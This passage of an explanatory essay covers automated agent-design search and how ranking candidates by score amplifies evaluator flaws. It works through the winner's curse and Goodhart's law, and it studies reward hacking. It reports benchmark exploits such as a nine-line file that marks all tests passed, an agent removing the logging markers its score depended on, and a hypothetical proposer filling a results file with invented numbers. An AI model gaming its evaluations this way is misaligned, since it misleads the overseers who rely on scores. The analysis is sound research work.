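# How selecting among many generated agent designs amplifies flaws in the evaluation

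## How automated search over agent designs works

In automated agent design search, a language model writes the AI agent's program instead of an engineer. The search runs each program on a set of tasks, scores the results, and uses the scores to decide which programs to build on and which one to keep. An agent here means a language model together with the code around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the scaffold, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The search usually modifies only the scaffold, which is quicker to change and easier to revert than the model's weights.

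The method saves labour, but the score only approximates what the designers want. Ranking many programs by that score therefore also ranks them by any errors in it.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe three components of automated agent design: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space determines which programs the search can produce. A search that only rewords prompts will never produce an agent with a new workflow, whereas a search over Python code can in theory produce any agent. The search algorithm includes a proposer, a selection rule and usually an archive. The proposer is a language model that writes candidates, which are the programs the search will score. The archive stores earlier candidates for the proposer to draw on. *ADIAS* (2026), a paper on designing interactive agents, describes a typical archive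 as a list of records, each holding a candidate's code, the transcripts of its runs, its measured performance and any notes the method adds. Selection rules vary between methods. For example, *GRAFT* (2026), which creates agents by recombining the code of earlier ones, returns the candidate in the final population with the highest score on a fixed validation set.

The evaluator, which Hu and colleagues call the evaluation function, is everything that turns a candidate's behaviour into a score, including the tasks, the grader, the scoring code and the number of runs. An error in any of these can affect the ranking.

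### One round of Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an algorithm named Meta Agent Search, whose proposer they call the meta agent. In their main experiments, the archive starts with agents that people designed, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

At the start of each round, the meta agent receives a prompt containing a short description of the task domain with an example question, a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code for querying a model, instructions on output format with examples of common coding mistakes, and the archive of discovered agents. The meta agent's task is to maximize the performance metric by proposing "interestingly new agents".

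The reply has three fields: reasoning, a name for the design, and the code of a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. The meta agent then reviews its proposal twice. It compares the design with the archive to check whether it is new, and it looks for bugs.

The evaluator then scores the candidate. On ARC, a collection of grid puzzles whose solver must infer a transformation rule from a few examples, it runs the candidate five times over 20 validation questions and computes the share of exact matches. For reading comprehension, mathematics and general knowledge, each validation set has 128 questions and the candidate gets one pass. For graduate-level science, there are 32 questions and five passes. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. The candidate then enters the archive with its metrics, even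 if its score is low.

The loop doesn't discard weak candidates or pick a parent for new ones. Selection pressure comes from the prompt, which gives the meta agent past designs and their results and instructs it to do better, and from the researchers, who decide at the end which agents to report. New candidates still reuse earlier designs. In the ARC run, a candidate from the third iteration generated several chains of reasoning, refined the answers and combined the best ones, and later candidates tended to build on that pattern. The best agent of the run drafts five solutions, collects comments on each from simulated reviewers with different specialities, revises them up to three times and merges the top three.

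That agent reached 13.7% on 60 ARC questions that were not used to score candidates during the search, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent, with both running on GPT-3.5. A held-out evaluation is the usual protection against a misleading validation score, but it is a little weaker here than it looks because Hu and colleagues also used the test questions to select agents. They ran every discovered agent on those questions and took the three with the best test accuracy for the experiments that moved ARC agents to other models.

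### Agents that rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent stays the same throughout the search. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed this fixed meta agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The title refers to the Gödel Machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Such proofs are impossible to obtain in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark score instead.

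The Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each iteration the system draws a parent from the archive and the parent edits its own codebase to produce a child. The draw favours agents that score well and have few children so far. For an agent with benchmark accuracy α and n working children, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

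and the probability of selection is w divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent at 50% accuracy has weight 0.5. A childless agent at 20% has about 0.047, so the draw picks the stronger agent roughly ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, though, its weight has fallen to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

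A separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, worded like a software issue, which the parent then implements. For the runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, this record includes the private tests used to judge whether a fix counts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement would make it easy to score well with hard-coded solutions. They report that they manually inspected logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

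The evaluator works in stages to save money. Each child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, then 50 more if it passes. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts 140 more. Children that can no longer edit code never enter the archive, and only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run kept that ability.

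Accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over the run. Keeping an archive seems to have mattered a good deal. A version that always modified its latest working agent ended at 23.0%, and one that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving code, including its own. They also warn that if the benchmark misses properties people care about, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In their side experiment on hallucination, a candidate removed the logging markers that its score depended on, a case covered in the later discussion of how far a change may reach.

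### How many candidates the searches score

The two agent searches above generated dozens of candidates rather than thousands. Meta Agent Search generated 25 in its ARC run and 30 in each of its other runs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80.

The large counts come from searches over ordinary programs, where each candidate is a piece of code, such as a packing heuristic, with no language model inside it. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues built the best-known of these searches, FunSearch, by pairing a language model with an automatic evaluator. FunSearch is commonly reported to use around two million programs for one problem instance. *QUBE* (2024), a later paper on the same family of methods, gives approximately 2.5 million samples and reports that other such searches typically stayed under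 10,000. Three more papers report counts between these figures: *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), which compares FunSearch with a variant that also trains the language model proposing the programs; *ExpEvolve* (2026), which ran the ShinkaEvolve system as a baseline; and *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which searches over programs that divide up radio network capacity.

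| Search | A candidate is | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search (Hu and colleagues) | a whole agent | 25 or 30 per run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | a whole agent | 80 per run |
| Radio network control (*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*) | an ordinary program | 64 per run, 4,480 over 70 runs |
| ShinkaEvolve baseline (*ExpEvolve*) | an ordinary program | 199 per run |
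| FunSearch and a trained variant (*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs*) | an ordinary program | results at 9,400, 16,000 and 22,400 |
| FunSearch, original work (*QUBE*) | an ordinary program | about 2.5 million |

The paper in the radio network row describes generating thousands of candidate programs. That total can mislead because it combines seven configurations with ten runs each, and each winner was selected from at most 64 candidates.

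Cost explains most of the gap. Scoring an ordinary program only requires executing it, while scoring an agent requires paying for every model call it makes on every task. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350, and a whole run at about $22,000 and two weeks. At that rate, evaluating 2.5 million candidates would cost $875 million. The same number of tasks on Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, cost about $5 with a cheaper model, so the barrier depends heavily on the benchmark and will change with prices. For now, claims about what happens after thousands of rounds of selection rest on evidence from programs, not agents.

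### Search score and true quality

The search score is the number a search uses to rank candidates. True quality is how well a candidate does what its designers wanted, across the full range of intended use. Nobody observes it directly, and a held-out evaluation only estimates it.

The best agent found by the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0% on the subset of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, scored 14.0% on the subset and 14.2% on the full benchmark. If selection inflates scores, the selected agent should show a gap like this and the starting agent should not. This is weak evidence on its own, because with about 50 tasks the standard error near 38% is roughly seven percentage points, about as large as the gap.

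A search score can differ from true quality in two ways that call for different remedies, and a simple decomposition keeps them apart. For one evaluation of one candidate, write

$$S = Q + B + \varepsilon$$

where S is the search score, Q is true quality on the same scale, B is undeserved credit that recurs at every evaluation, and ε is random error that averages to zero.

The random part is evaluator noise, the variation in an unchanged candidate's score from one evaluation to the next. Language models sample their answers, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If a candidate has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so 40% followed by 60% would not be surprising. Averaging five passes, as Hu and colleagues did on ARC, reduces the standard deviation to about 5 points.

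The recurring part, B, comes from evaluator flaws. An evaluator flaw is a repeatable error that gives some behaviour more credit than it deserves. For example, a grader for arithmetic problems might mark a reply correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. A candidate whose prompt leads the model to list a dozen possible answers would then get the same unearned credit every time it is evaluated. Listing many answers is a shortcut, a behaviour that gains search score through a flaw rather than through true quality. A shortcut can arise without anyone planning it, since a proposer that wrote "consider every possible answer" in the hope of more careful reasoning would have produced the same candidate.

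More runs shrink the random error ε but don't change the undeserved credit B. They also don't remove the advantage a candidate gets when a small, fixed set of tasks happens to suit it; only new tasks can show that this advantage was luck. A search that keeps the candidate with the largest score S favours high quality, but it also favours lucky draws and undeserved credit, which is the root of what statisticians call the winner's curse.

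### Flaws in agent benchmarks

Whether this matters in practice depends on how common evaluator flaws are. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such flaws using BenchJack, an auditing tool they built that directs a coding agent through a benchmark's source code. They ran it on ten widely used agent benchmarks, with about 8,600 tasks in all, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop use, terminal work and other areas.

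BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores an agent, scans for known kinds of flaws, and then tries to build an exploit that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Earning a high score this way is called reward hacking, and BenchJack does it deliberately to measure how vulnerable the benchmark is.

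The audit reported 219 distinct flaws and produced working exploits on all ten benchmarks. On nine of them the exploit scored close to perfect without solving a single task. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

- the agent and the evaluator share an environment
- reference answers lie within the agent's reach
- the evaluator executes code or data that the agent supplied
- text in the agent's output can steer a language model that acts as judge
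- the grader matches strings too loosely
- the scoring logic has gaps
- the evaluator accepts test results that the agent could have altered
- the agent has more permissions than the task needs

Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and the benchmark-wide ones caused nearly all the damage. The ten benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to rank its agents. Its evaluator reads test results from inside a container that the agent's patch can modify, so a nine-line file is enough to mark every test as passed.

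One round of patches stopped most of the original exploits, but a new BenchJack audit of the patched versions showed that the share of hackable tasks had dropped by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and up to three rounds of patching brought their share below 10%. In several of the others, the agent and the evaluator are so closely coupled that Wang and colleagues think only a redesign would fix them.

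These numbers measure opportunities to cheat. An auditor who has the source code and is told to cheat will find flaws that an ordinary search may never find. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also give some reason to think that its agents improved without cheating. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, come closer to measuring how often agents exploit such flaws. They examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks, checking whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent took it and whether the grader rewarded it. On a benchmark called Frontier Science, they found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs. A language model made the initial judgements, and a separate step checked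 them against the run records. Shao and colleagues also point out that a faulty scoring path can produce a misleading score even when the agent does nothing strategic.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these failures carries the name of Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed, while writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version runs: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The Goodhart effect in a search is the weakening of the link between search score and true quality as the search pushes the score up. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways in which it can happen:

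- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, the relationship seen in the ordinary range may no longer hold.
- Causal: where the measure and the goal merely correlate, forcing the measure up need not move the goal.
- Adversarial: once a measure is a target, parties with other aims have a reason to make their own behaviour score well on it.

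Evaluator noise is enough to produce the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. A flaw that only unusually high-scoring candidates exploit is an example of the extremal variant. Only the adversarial variant requires a person or system with its own goals.

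## Why the top-ranked candidate concentrates the evaluator's errors

The proof of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law shows that the winner's score will tend to overstate the winner's true quality. Automated agent search meets the proof's conditions almost by construction. Whether a longer search also returns a worse agent depends on a further assumption about the errors.

### The premises

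Write X for the whole error in a search score, meaning the undeserved credit B plus the random part ε, so that S = Q + X. The argument then has four premises:

1. A candidate's search score is its true quality plus an error.
2. The error differs from one candidate to another.
3. The search ranks candidates by score alone.
4. The search scores many candidates.

The candidate with the largest sum of quality and evaluator error ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show which of the two put it there.

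The argument needs each premise. If a grader added five points to every candidate, premise 2 would fail, and the scores would be wrong but the ranking would be right. With a single candidate, premise 4 fails, and luck is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. Premise 3 describes only the ranking step. People can still read the winner's code afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the ranking has already determined which code they read first. None of the four premises concerns what a candidate, or the model that wrote it, is trying to achieve.

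### Deriving the winner's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out the consequence for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average out to the option's true value over many repetitions of the analysis, the client should expect the recommended option to be worth less than its estimate.

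The proof takes one line. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate with the highest true quality. By definition the winner scores at least as high as b, whatever the errors turn out to be. Averaging over the errors gives

$$E[S_w] \;\ge\; E[S_b] \;=\; Q_b \;\ge\; E[Q_w]$$

The equality in the middle holds because b's score is unbiased, and the last step holds because no candidate is better than b. The winner's expected score is therefore at least as high as its expected quality, and strictly higher if another candidate has any chance of outscoring b.

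This applies directly to random error. It also applies to undeserved credit if we average over the candidates that the proposer might have written and the average credit is the same at every level of quality. A constant average shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

If three options are equally good and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. For 30 options, about as many candidates as Meta Agent Search generates in a run, the average excess is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

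Real differences in quality shrink the gap, because the best option then tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this effect in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22), and the best option wins 73% of the time. When the values lie three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. An agent search is probably closer to the first case once it produces small variations on one good design, since those candidates differ little in quality.

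Candidates in a search usually face the same tasks, so their errors aren't independent, but the proof doesn't assume independence. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers picking the best of several models after seeing data common to all of them, and finds that the premium from selection is never negative. Shared luck makes the premium smaller because it can't affect which candidate wins. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the disappointment for three equal options drops from 0.85 to 0.60.

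Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy. Before choosing, the analyst combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which pulls high estimates down. If all estimates are equally reliable and share the same prior, this corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, but the ranking can change if reliability varies. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels can be off by as much as 19 either way, and the highest of those labels is 60. Anyone who ranks by label therefore picks a box of 45 coins over the box of 50. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar problem when it compares agents scored on 60 tasks with agents scored on 200, because scores from fewer tasks are less reliable.

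However, the Bayesian correction is only as accurate as the analyst's description of the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator has a flaw nobody has thought of, the prior won't account for it.

### A first example: the score misleads, but the winner improves

Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of n standard normal draws averages about 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Multiplying by 1.41 gives mean winning scores of about 2.2, 3.5, 4.6 and 5.4.

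The winner's expected quality follows from a standard result for normal variables:

$$E[Q \mid S=s] \;=\; \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_X^2}\; s$$

In this example, true quality and evaluator error have equal variance, so on average half of a score is quality and half is error. The winner among 10 candidates has a mean true quality of 1.1, and its score overstates that by 1.1. Among 10,000 candidates, both figures rise to 2.7. The larger search therefore finds a better agent on average, but the agent's score overstates its quality by more.

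At every pool size, the winner this evaluator picks has about 71% of the true quality of the winner a perfect evaluator would pick. The percentage is lower for a worse evaluator. If the error had twice the standard deviation of quality, the winner among 1,000 candidates would score about 7.2 but have a true quality of only 1.4. Adding candidates would still improve the winner on average.

The score does become less useful for telling the top candidates apart, though it still separates good candidates from mediocre ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that when quality and error are jointly normal, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. They call the case benign if quality keeps rising with the cut-off. In the example, the correlation is 0.71 over the whole pool but only about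 0.24 among candidates that score above 4.6.

### A second example: a rare design that always wins

Suppose the proposer also writes, at random, one candidate in every 1,000 that always receives the top score because it exploits an evaluator flaw. Its true quality is 0, which is average for the pool. The BenchJack exploits suggest that such designs can exist, but the rate of one in 1,000 is invented.

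A pool of n candidates contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it does, the winner's quality is 0; otherwise, the first example applies.

| Candidates scored | Winner's mean true quality, first example | Chance that the pool holds the exploit | Winner's mean true quality, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
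| 10,000 | 2.7 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

Mean quality peaks at about 1.6, somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates, and then collapses. The drop is more abrupt in a single search than in the average. With 1,000 candidates, a search has a 37% chance of returning an agent with a quality of about 2.3 and a 63% chance of returning one with a quality of zero, so it almost never returns one near the mean of 0.8.

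A search is more likely than not to find the exploit once the number of candidates reaches about 0.7 divided by the rate at which the proposer writes it. For an exploit that appears in one design in 1,000, that is roughly 700 candidates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 candidates would include such a design about 8% of the time, and would include a one-in-100 design about 55% of the time. These figures assume that candidates are drawn independently, which isn't true of a search that builds on its own earlier candidates.

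The four premises hold in both examples, so they can't explain why quality falls in the second. The extra premise is that some errors are unrelated to quality and large enough to rank a candidate above the best candidates without such errors. Anyone who argues that a longer search will return a worse agent needs a premise like this and evidence for it. Showing that the winning score overstates the agent's quality requires much weaker assumptions.

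### What the tails of the error distribution decide

For cases between these two, the general question is whether a very high score is more likely to come from very high quality or from a very large error. Thomas and Kwa (2023) answered this for independent quality and error in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) later published the result in a formal paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their model tracks the average quality of all candidates that score above a threshold t as t rises. Keeping the best of n candidates is slightly different, but increasing n raises the winning score much as raising the threshold does.

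The answer depends on how fast the probability of extreme values falls in the tails of the two distributions. In a normal distribution, which has a light tail, a draw more than four standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of exceeding five. In a heavy tail, the probability falls far more slowly. For example, if the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, a draw above 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5.

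Suppose a candidate's score of 10 is the sum of its quality and the evaluator's error. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, because two moderately rare values together are far more probable than one extremely rare value. High scorers therefore have a good deal of quality. If the probability density of each part instead falls off as exp(−√|x|), which is a heavy tail, the 10 and 0 split is nearly four times as likely as the even one. A high scorer is then either excellent or badly mismeasured, and most high scores come from whichever part has the heavier tail.

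Kwa and colleagues state the condition for failure as follows. Quality has a finite mean. The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means, roughly, that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter than the tail of error:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^{\,p}\,\Pr(Q>t)}{\Pr(X>t)} = 0 \quad \text{for some } p>1$$

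Under these conditions, the average quality of candidates above the threshold approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises. The paper also proves that average quality rises without limit with the threshold if quality has no upper limit and the error's tail is so light that Pr(X > t+1)/Pr(X > t) tends to zero. The first example meets this second set of conditions.

A heavy tail in the error isn't enough to make selection fail. Thomas and Kwa point out that if quality has the heavier tail by a similar margin, selected candidates score highly almost entirely because of their quality. They also describe a case in which both tails are heavy but the error's is heavier. In that case, average quality rises under mild selection and falls back as selection gets stronger, much as in the second example.

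The word "catastrophic" in both titles means that the selected candidate is no better than one picked at random. A commenter objected that this is hardly a catastrophe, since the search started from random candidates. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant the word as in the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting", and that nothing worse can happen under independence. In an agent search, developers would still pay for a whole run and get a design no better than a typical first draft.

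There is little evidence on how heavy the tails of real evaluation errors are. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. They scored 16,000 short texts with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. That may not carry over to agent benchmarks. A flaw that lets one file mark every test as passed puts a lump of probability at the top of the scale, as in the second example, rather than producing a smooth tail.

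### When error depends on quality

The weakest part of these results is the assumption that error and quality are independent. Another commenter on the post objected that people usually worry about what is effectively the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, where the two are unlikely to be independent. Thomas and Kwa agree that the assumption fails in practice. They expect more complicated plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to evaluate, although some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

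Selection can do much more harm when the evaluator's error depends on quality, even if the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. For example, an evaluator might score every good candidate exactly but give a bad candidate of quality −5 a score of either 25 or −35 with equal probability, which averages −5. In general, it gives a bad candidate of quality −q a score of q² half the time. A good candidate needs a quality of 25 to score 25, and that is far rarer than a quality of −5 if extremes in both directions are exponentially rare. Terrible candidates then fill the top of the ranking, and stronger selection picks even worse ones.

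In a second case from Kwa and colleagues, which is less extreme and perhaps more troubling, quality is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If every candidate is subject to that error, strong selection still raises quality without limit. Removing the error for all candidates except those with quality between −1 and 1 makes the evaluator more accurate. But the winner's quality can then no longer rise without limit, because the highest scores come from middling candidates with large positive errors. Selection worked before the change because good candidates were overestimated as often as mediocre ones.

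Majka and El-Mhamdi studied the dependence between error and quality more systematically. In one of their models, quality can't go below zero, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to go with low quality. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected candidates falls to zero, the worst possible value, rather than to the pool's average. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then implies an even worse candidate.

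Their result for normal distributions is more reassuring, but it has a condition that is easy to miss. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of error and c the covariance between them, the average quality of candidates that score above a high threshold m is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

They assume that quality varies more than error does, which keeps the numerator positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, errors vary widely and tend to favour weak candidates. The fraction is then −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less quality. Both distributions are normal here, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. This could happen in an agent search if code that exploits a flaw replaced code that does the task.

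Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why their own measurements seem to conflict with that result.

### Do bounded scores remove the problem?

A benchmark score usually lies between 0% and 100%, so its error cannot exceed 100 points and has no heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic failure in the training setting they study, but this does not necessarily make agent searches safe.

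The objection is right that the theorem on failure can't apply literally to a bounded score. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires quality to have no upper limit, and true accuracy also stops at 100%. On a bounded scale, the result of selection depends on how the evaluator's errors compare with the spread of quality among the candidates the proposer writes.

Suppose true accuracy averages 40% across candidates, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores have no noise. The best of 1,000 honest candidates then scores about 56%, and the best of 10,000 about 59%. An exploit that scores 100% beats them all, so the second example still holds. A flaw that adds 15 points to an average candidate's score raises it to 55%, which would often beat the best of 100 honest candidates (about 53%) but would usually lose to the best of 1,000. In the extra premise, "large" therefore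 means large compared with the 5-point spread, which is a small part of the 100-point scale.

Compressing the scale of the scores doesn't help either, because a search that keeps the top scorer uses only their order. Any transformation that preserves the order leaves the same candidate in first place, however light it makes the tails of the score distribution. In training that follows the average reward, by contrast, clipping extreme rewards changes what the system learns, and Kwa and colleagues discuss it as a possible fix.

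A small bound on the error does help. If flaws can add at most 3 points to a score, then, leaving luck aside, a winner that scores 60% has a true quality of at least 57%. A flaw confined to one task out of 100 can add at most 1 point. The benchmark-wide flaws that Wang and colleagues found have no such limit.

### What fresh test items can and cannot remove

Another common reply is that the designers can simply test the winner on new tasks. This works well against luck. Let S′ be the winner's score on fresh items, with random error that is independent of the search. That error averages to zero for the winner just as it does for any other candidate, so

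$$E[S' \mid \text{chosen}] = E[Q \mid \text{chosen}] + E[B \mid \text{chosen}]$$

The luck has gone, but the undeserved credit B remains, and the search has selected for it.

In the first example, the winner among 1,000 candidates scores 4.6 but has a true quality of 2.3. If all of the error was luck, the fresh score averages 2.3, which removes the whole exaggeration. If all of it was credit from flaws that the new items share, the fresh score averages 4.6 again. If each source contributes half of the error variance, the fresh score averages about 3.4, which looks like a successful correction but is still about 50% too high.

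New items remove only the errors that they don't share with the old ones. These include luck in the model's sampling, luck in which tasks suited the winner, and flaws in single items, such as a wrong answer key. Any flaw in the grader, the scoring code or the environment where the agent runs remains. An agent that exploited the flaw in SWE-bench Verified, for example, would also pass a thousand new bug reports scored in the same way. New items also can't show that the whole family of tasks is narrower than the intended use.

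*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found the same mistake in a different field. Researchers there use past data to learn a decision rule, such as which city should receive which refugee, and then estimate how much the rule would improve outcomes. Nobody has observed the outcomes under the new rule, so the researchers predict them with a statistical model. Of 55 papers on such methods in *Management Science*, 53 relied on a model in this way. Some researchers defended this practice by splitting the data, learning the rule from one half and training a separate model on the other half to evaluate it.

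Splitting the data removes the noise that the two halves don't share, but systematic bias remains if both models make the same simplifications. To measure this effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee-matching problem in which no rule could do better than random assignment. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published work had claimed for real data. This doesn't show that the real gains were zero, and they note that one of the research teams has since used a more direct method to establish gains. If the historical assignments were random, that method can judge a rule using only the held-out cases where the rule's choice matches the actual assignment, so it needs no model to predict outcomes for the rest.

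The comparison with agent benchmarks is limited because a benchmark involves running the agent and observing what it does. The comparison fits best when the grader is a learned model, because its tendencies will be the same on every new set of answers.

Bastani and colleagues also point out that a bias can be small and stable on ordinary data but become large on the unusual cases that optimization favours. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *WingBench*, in searches over aircraft wings. Their learned model predicts a wing's performance in about a second, while the full simulation takes around 30 processor-core hours. The model often gave strong scores to wings in regions where the simulation tended to fail to produce a valid result. Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict these failures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers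 scored 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data, but 0.41 to 0.75 on designs proposed by the optimizers. Wings aren't agents, and a failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is bad. Still, a grader that agrees with human judgement on a random sample of candidates may do much worse on the few ranked highest.

An evaluation that lacks the shared flaw exposes it. Suppose a second evaluator also gives undeserved credit, B′, which is unrelated to the first evaluator's B. The search never selected for B′, so the winner's B′ is on average no larger than any other candidate's, and the winner loses the advantage that B gave it. A different grader or an isolated environment can expose the flaw even with the old tasks.

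## Gaming that no agent intended

Selecting designs by rank can reward gaming even when no one intended it, but the gaming in real searches may still be deliberate. Language models now propose the designs, and they can read a scoring rule and reason about how to beat it. Anyone who calls a shortcut unintended therefore has to specify who didn't intend it.

### Where intent could lie

An intention to cheat could sit in the selection rule, the candidate or the proposer.

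The selection rule cannot have intended the gaming, because it only compares scores and keeps the candidate with the higher one. It contains no information about what the designers wanted.

Whether a candidate can intend to game its evaluation depends on what kind of program it is. An ordinary program, such as a packing heuristic, can't intend anything, but an agent contains a language model, which might work out during a run that the grader only checks the last line of its answer and deliberately exploit this.

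Intentional gaming would most plausibly come from the proposer, which writes the candidate designs. A language model in this role is usually given the objective and often detailed scores. Its training data may also include examples of how people have cheated on similar tests.

Under a workable definition, a shortcut is intended if some part of the search internally represents a gap between the search score and true quality, and produces the shortcut because of that gap. Otherwise it is unintended. Aiming for a high score isn't enough to show intent, since the prompt usually asks for one, and neither is knowing how the evaluator works, since a model might use that knowledge to do the task better. The absence of an instruction to cheat shows only what the designers intended.

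Intent affects how often shortcuts turn up. In the earlier example with one exploit per 1,000 candidates, a search needed about 700 candidates for a better-than-even chance of finding it. A proposer that looked for flaws and wrote an exploit one time in ten would need about seven. Intent also affects which remedies can work. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of cheating may catch a planned exploit but will miss an unplanned one. Repairing the evaluator works against both.

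### Three test cases

A search that changes programs at random might produce one that never finishes. If the scoring code mistakenly counts a timeout as a pass, that program takes first place. Nothing in the search represents the flaw, so the shortcut is unintended, even if it looks cunning to someone who reads the code afterwards.

Suppose the proposer is a language model that concludes it can't solve a task, notices that the evaluator only reads a results file, and writes a program that fills the file with invented numbers. The proposer intended this shortcut, even though nobody asked it to cheat and the selection rule kept the program by the same comparison as in the timeout case.

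A model that tunes a program for the conditions under which the evaluator measures it is harder to classify. Programmers routinely write a fast path, which is special code for the common case, and leave slower general code for everything else. If the model assumes the measured conditions are typical of real use, it is not knowingly exploiting a gap between the two. If it understands that users need other conditions too, and neglects them because nobody measures them, the shortcut is intended. The code can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the model took into account. Usually the only such evidence is a short written explanation, which may be incomplete.

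### A search over GPU programs

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied this kind of tuning in searches over kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The candidates are ordinary programs, so only the proposer could have any intent.

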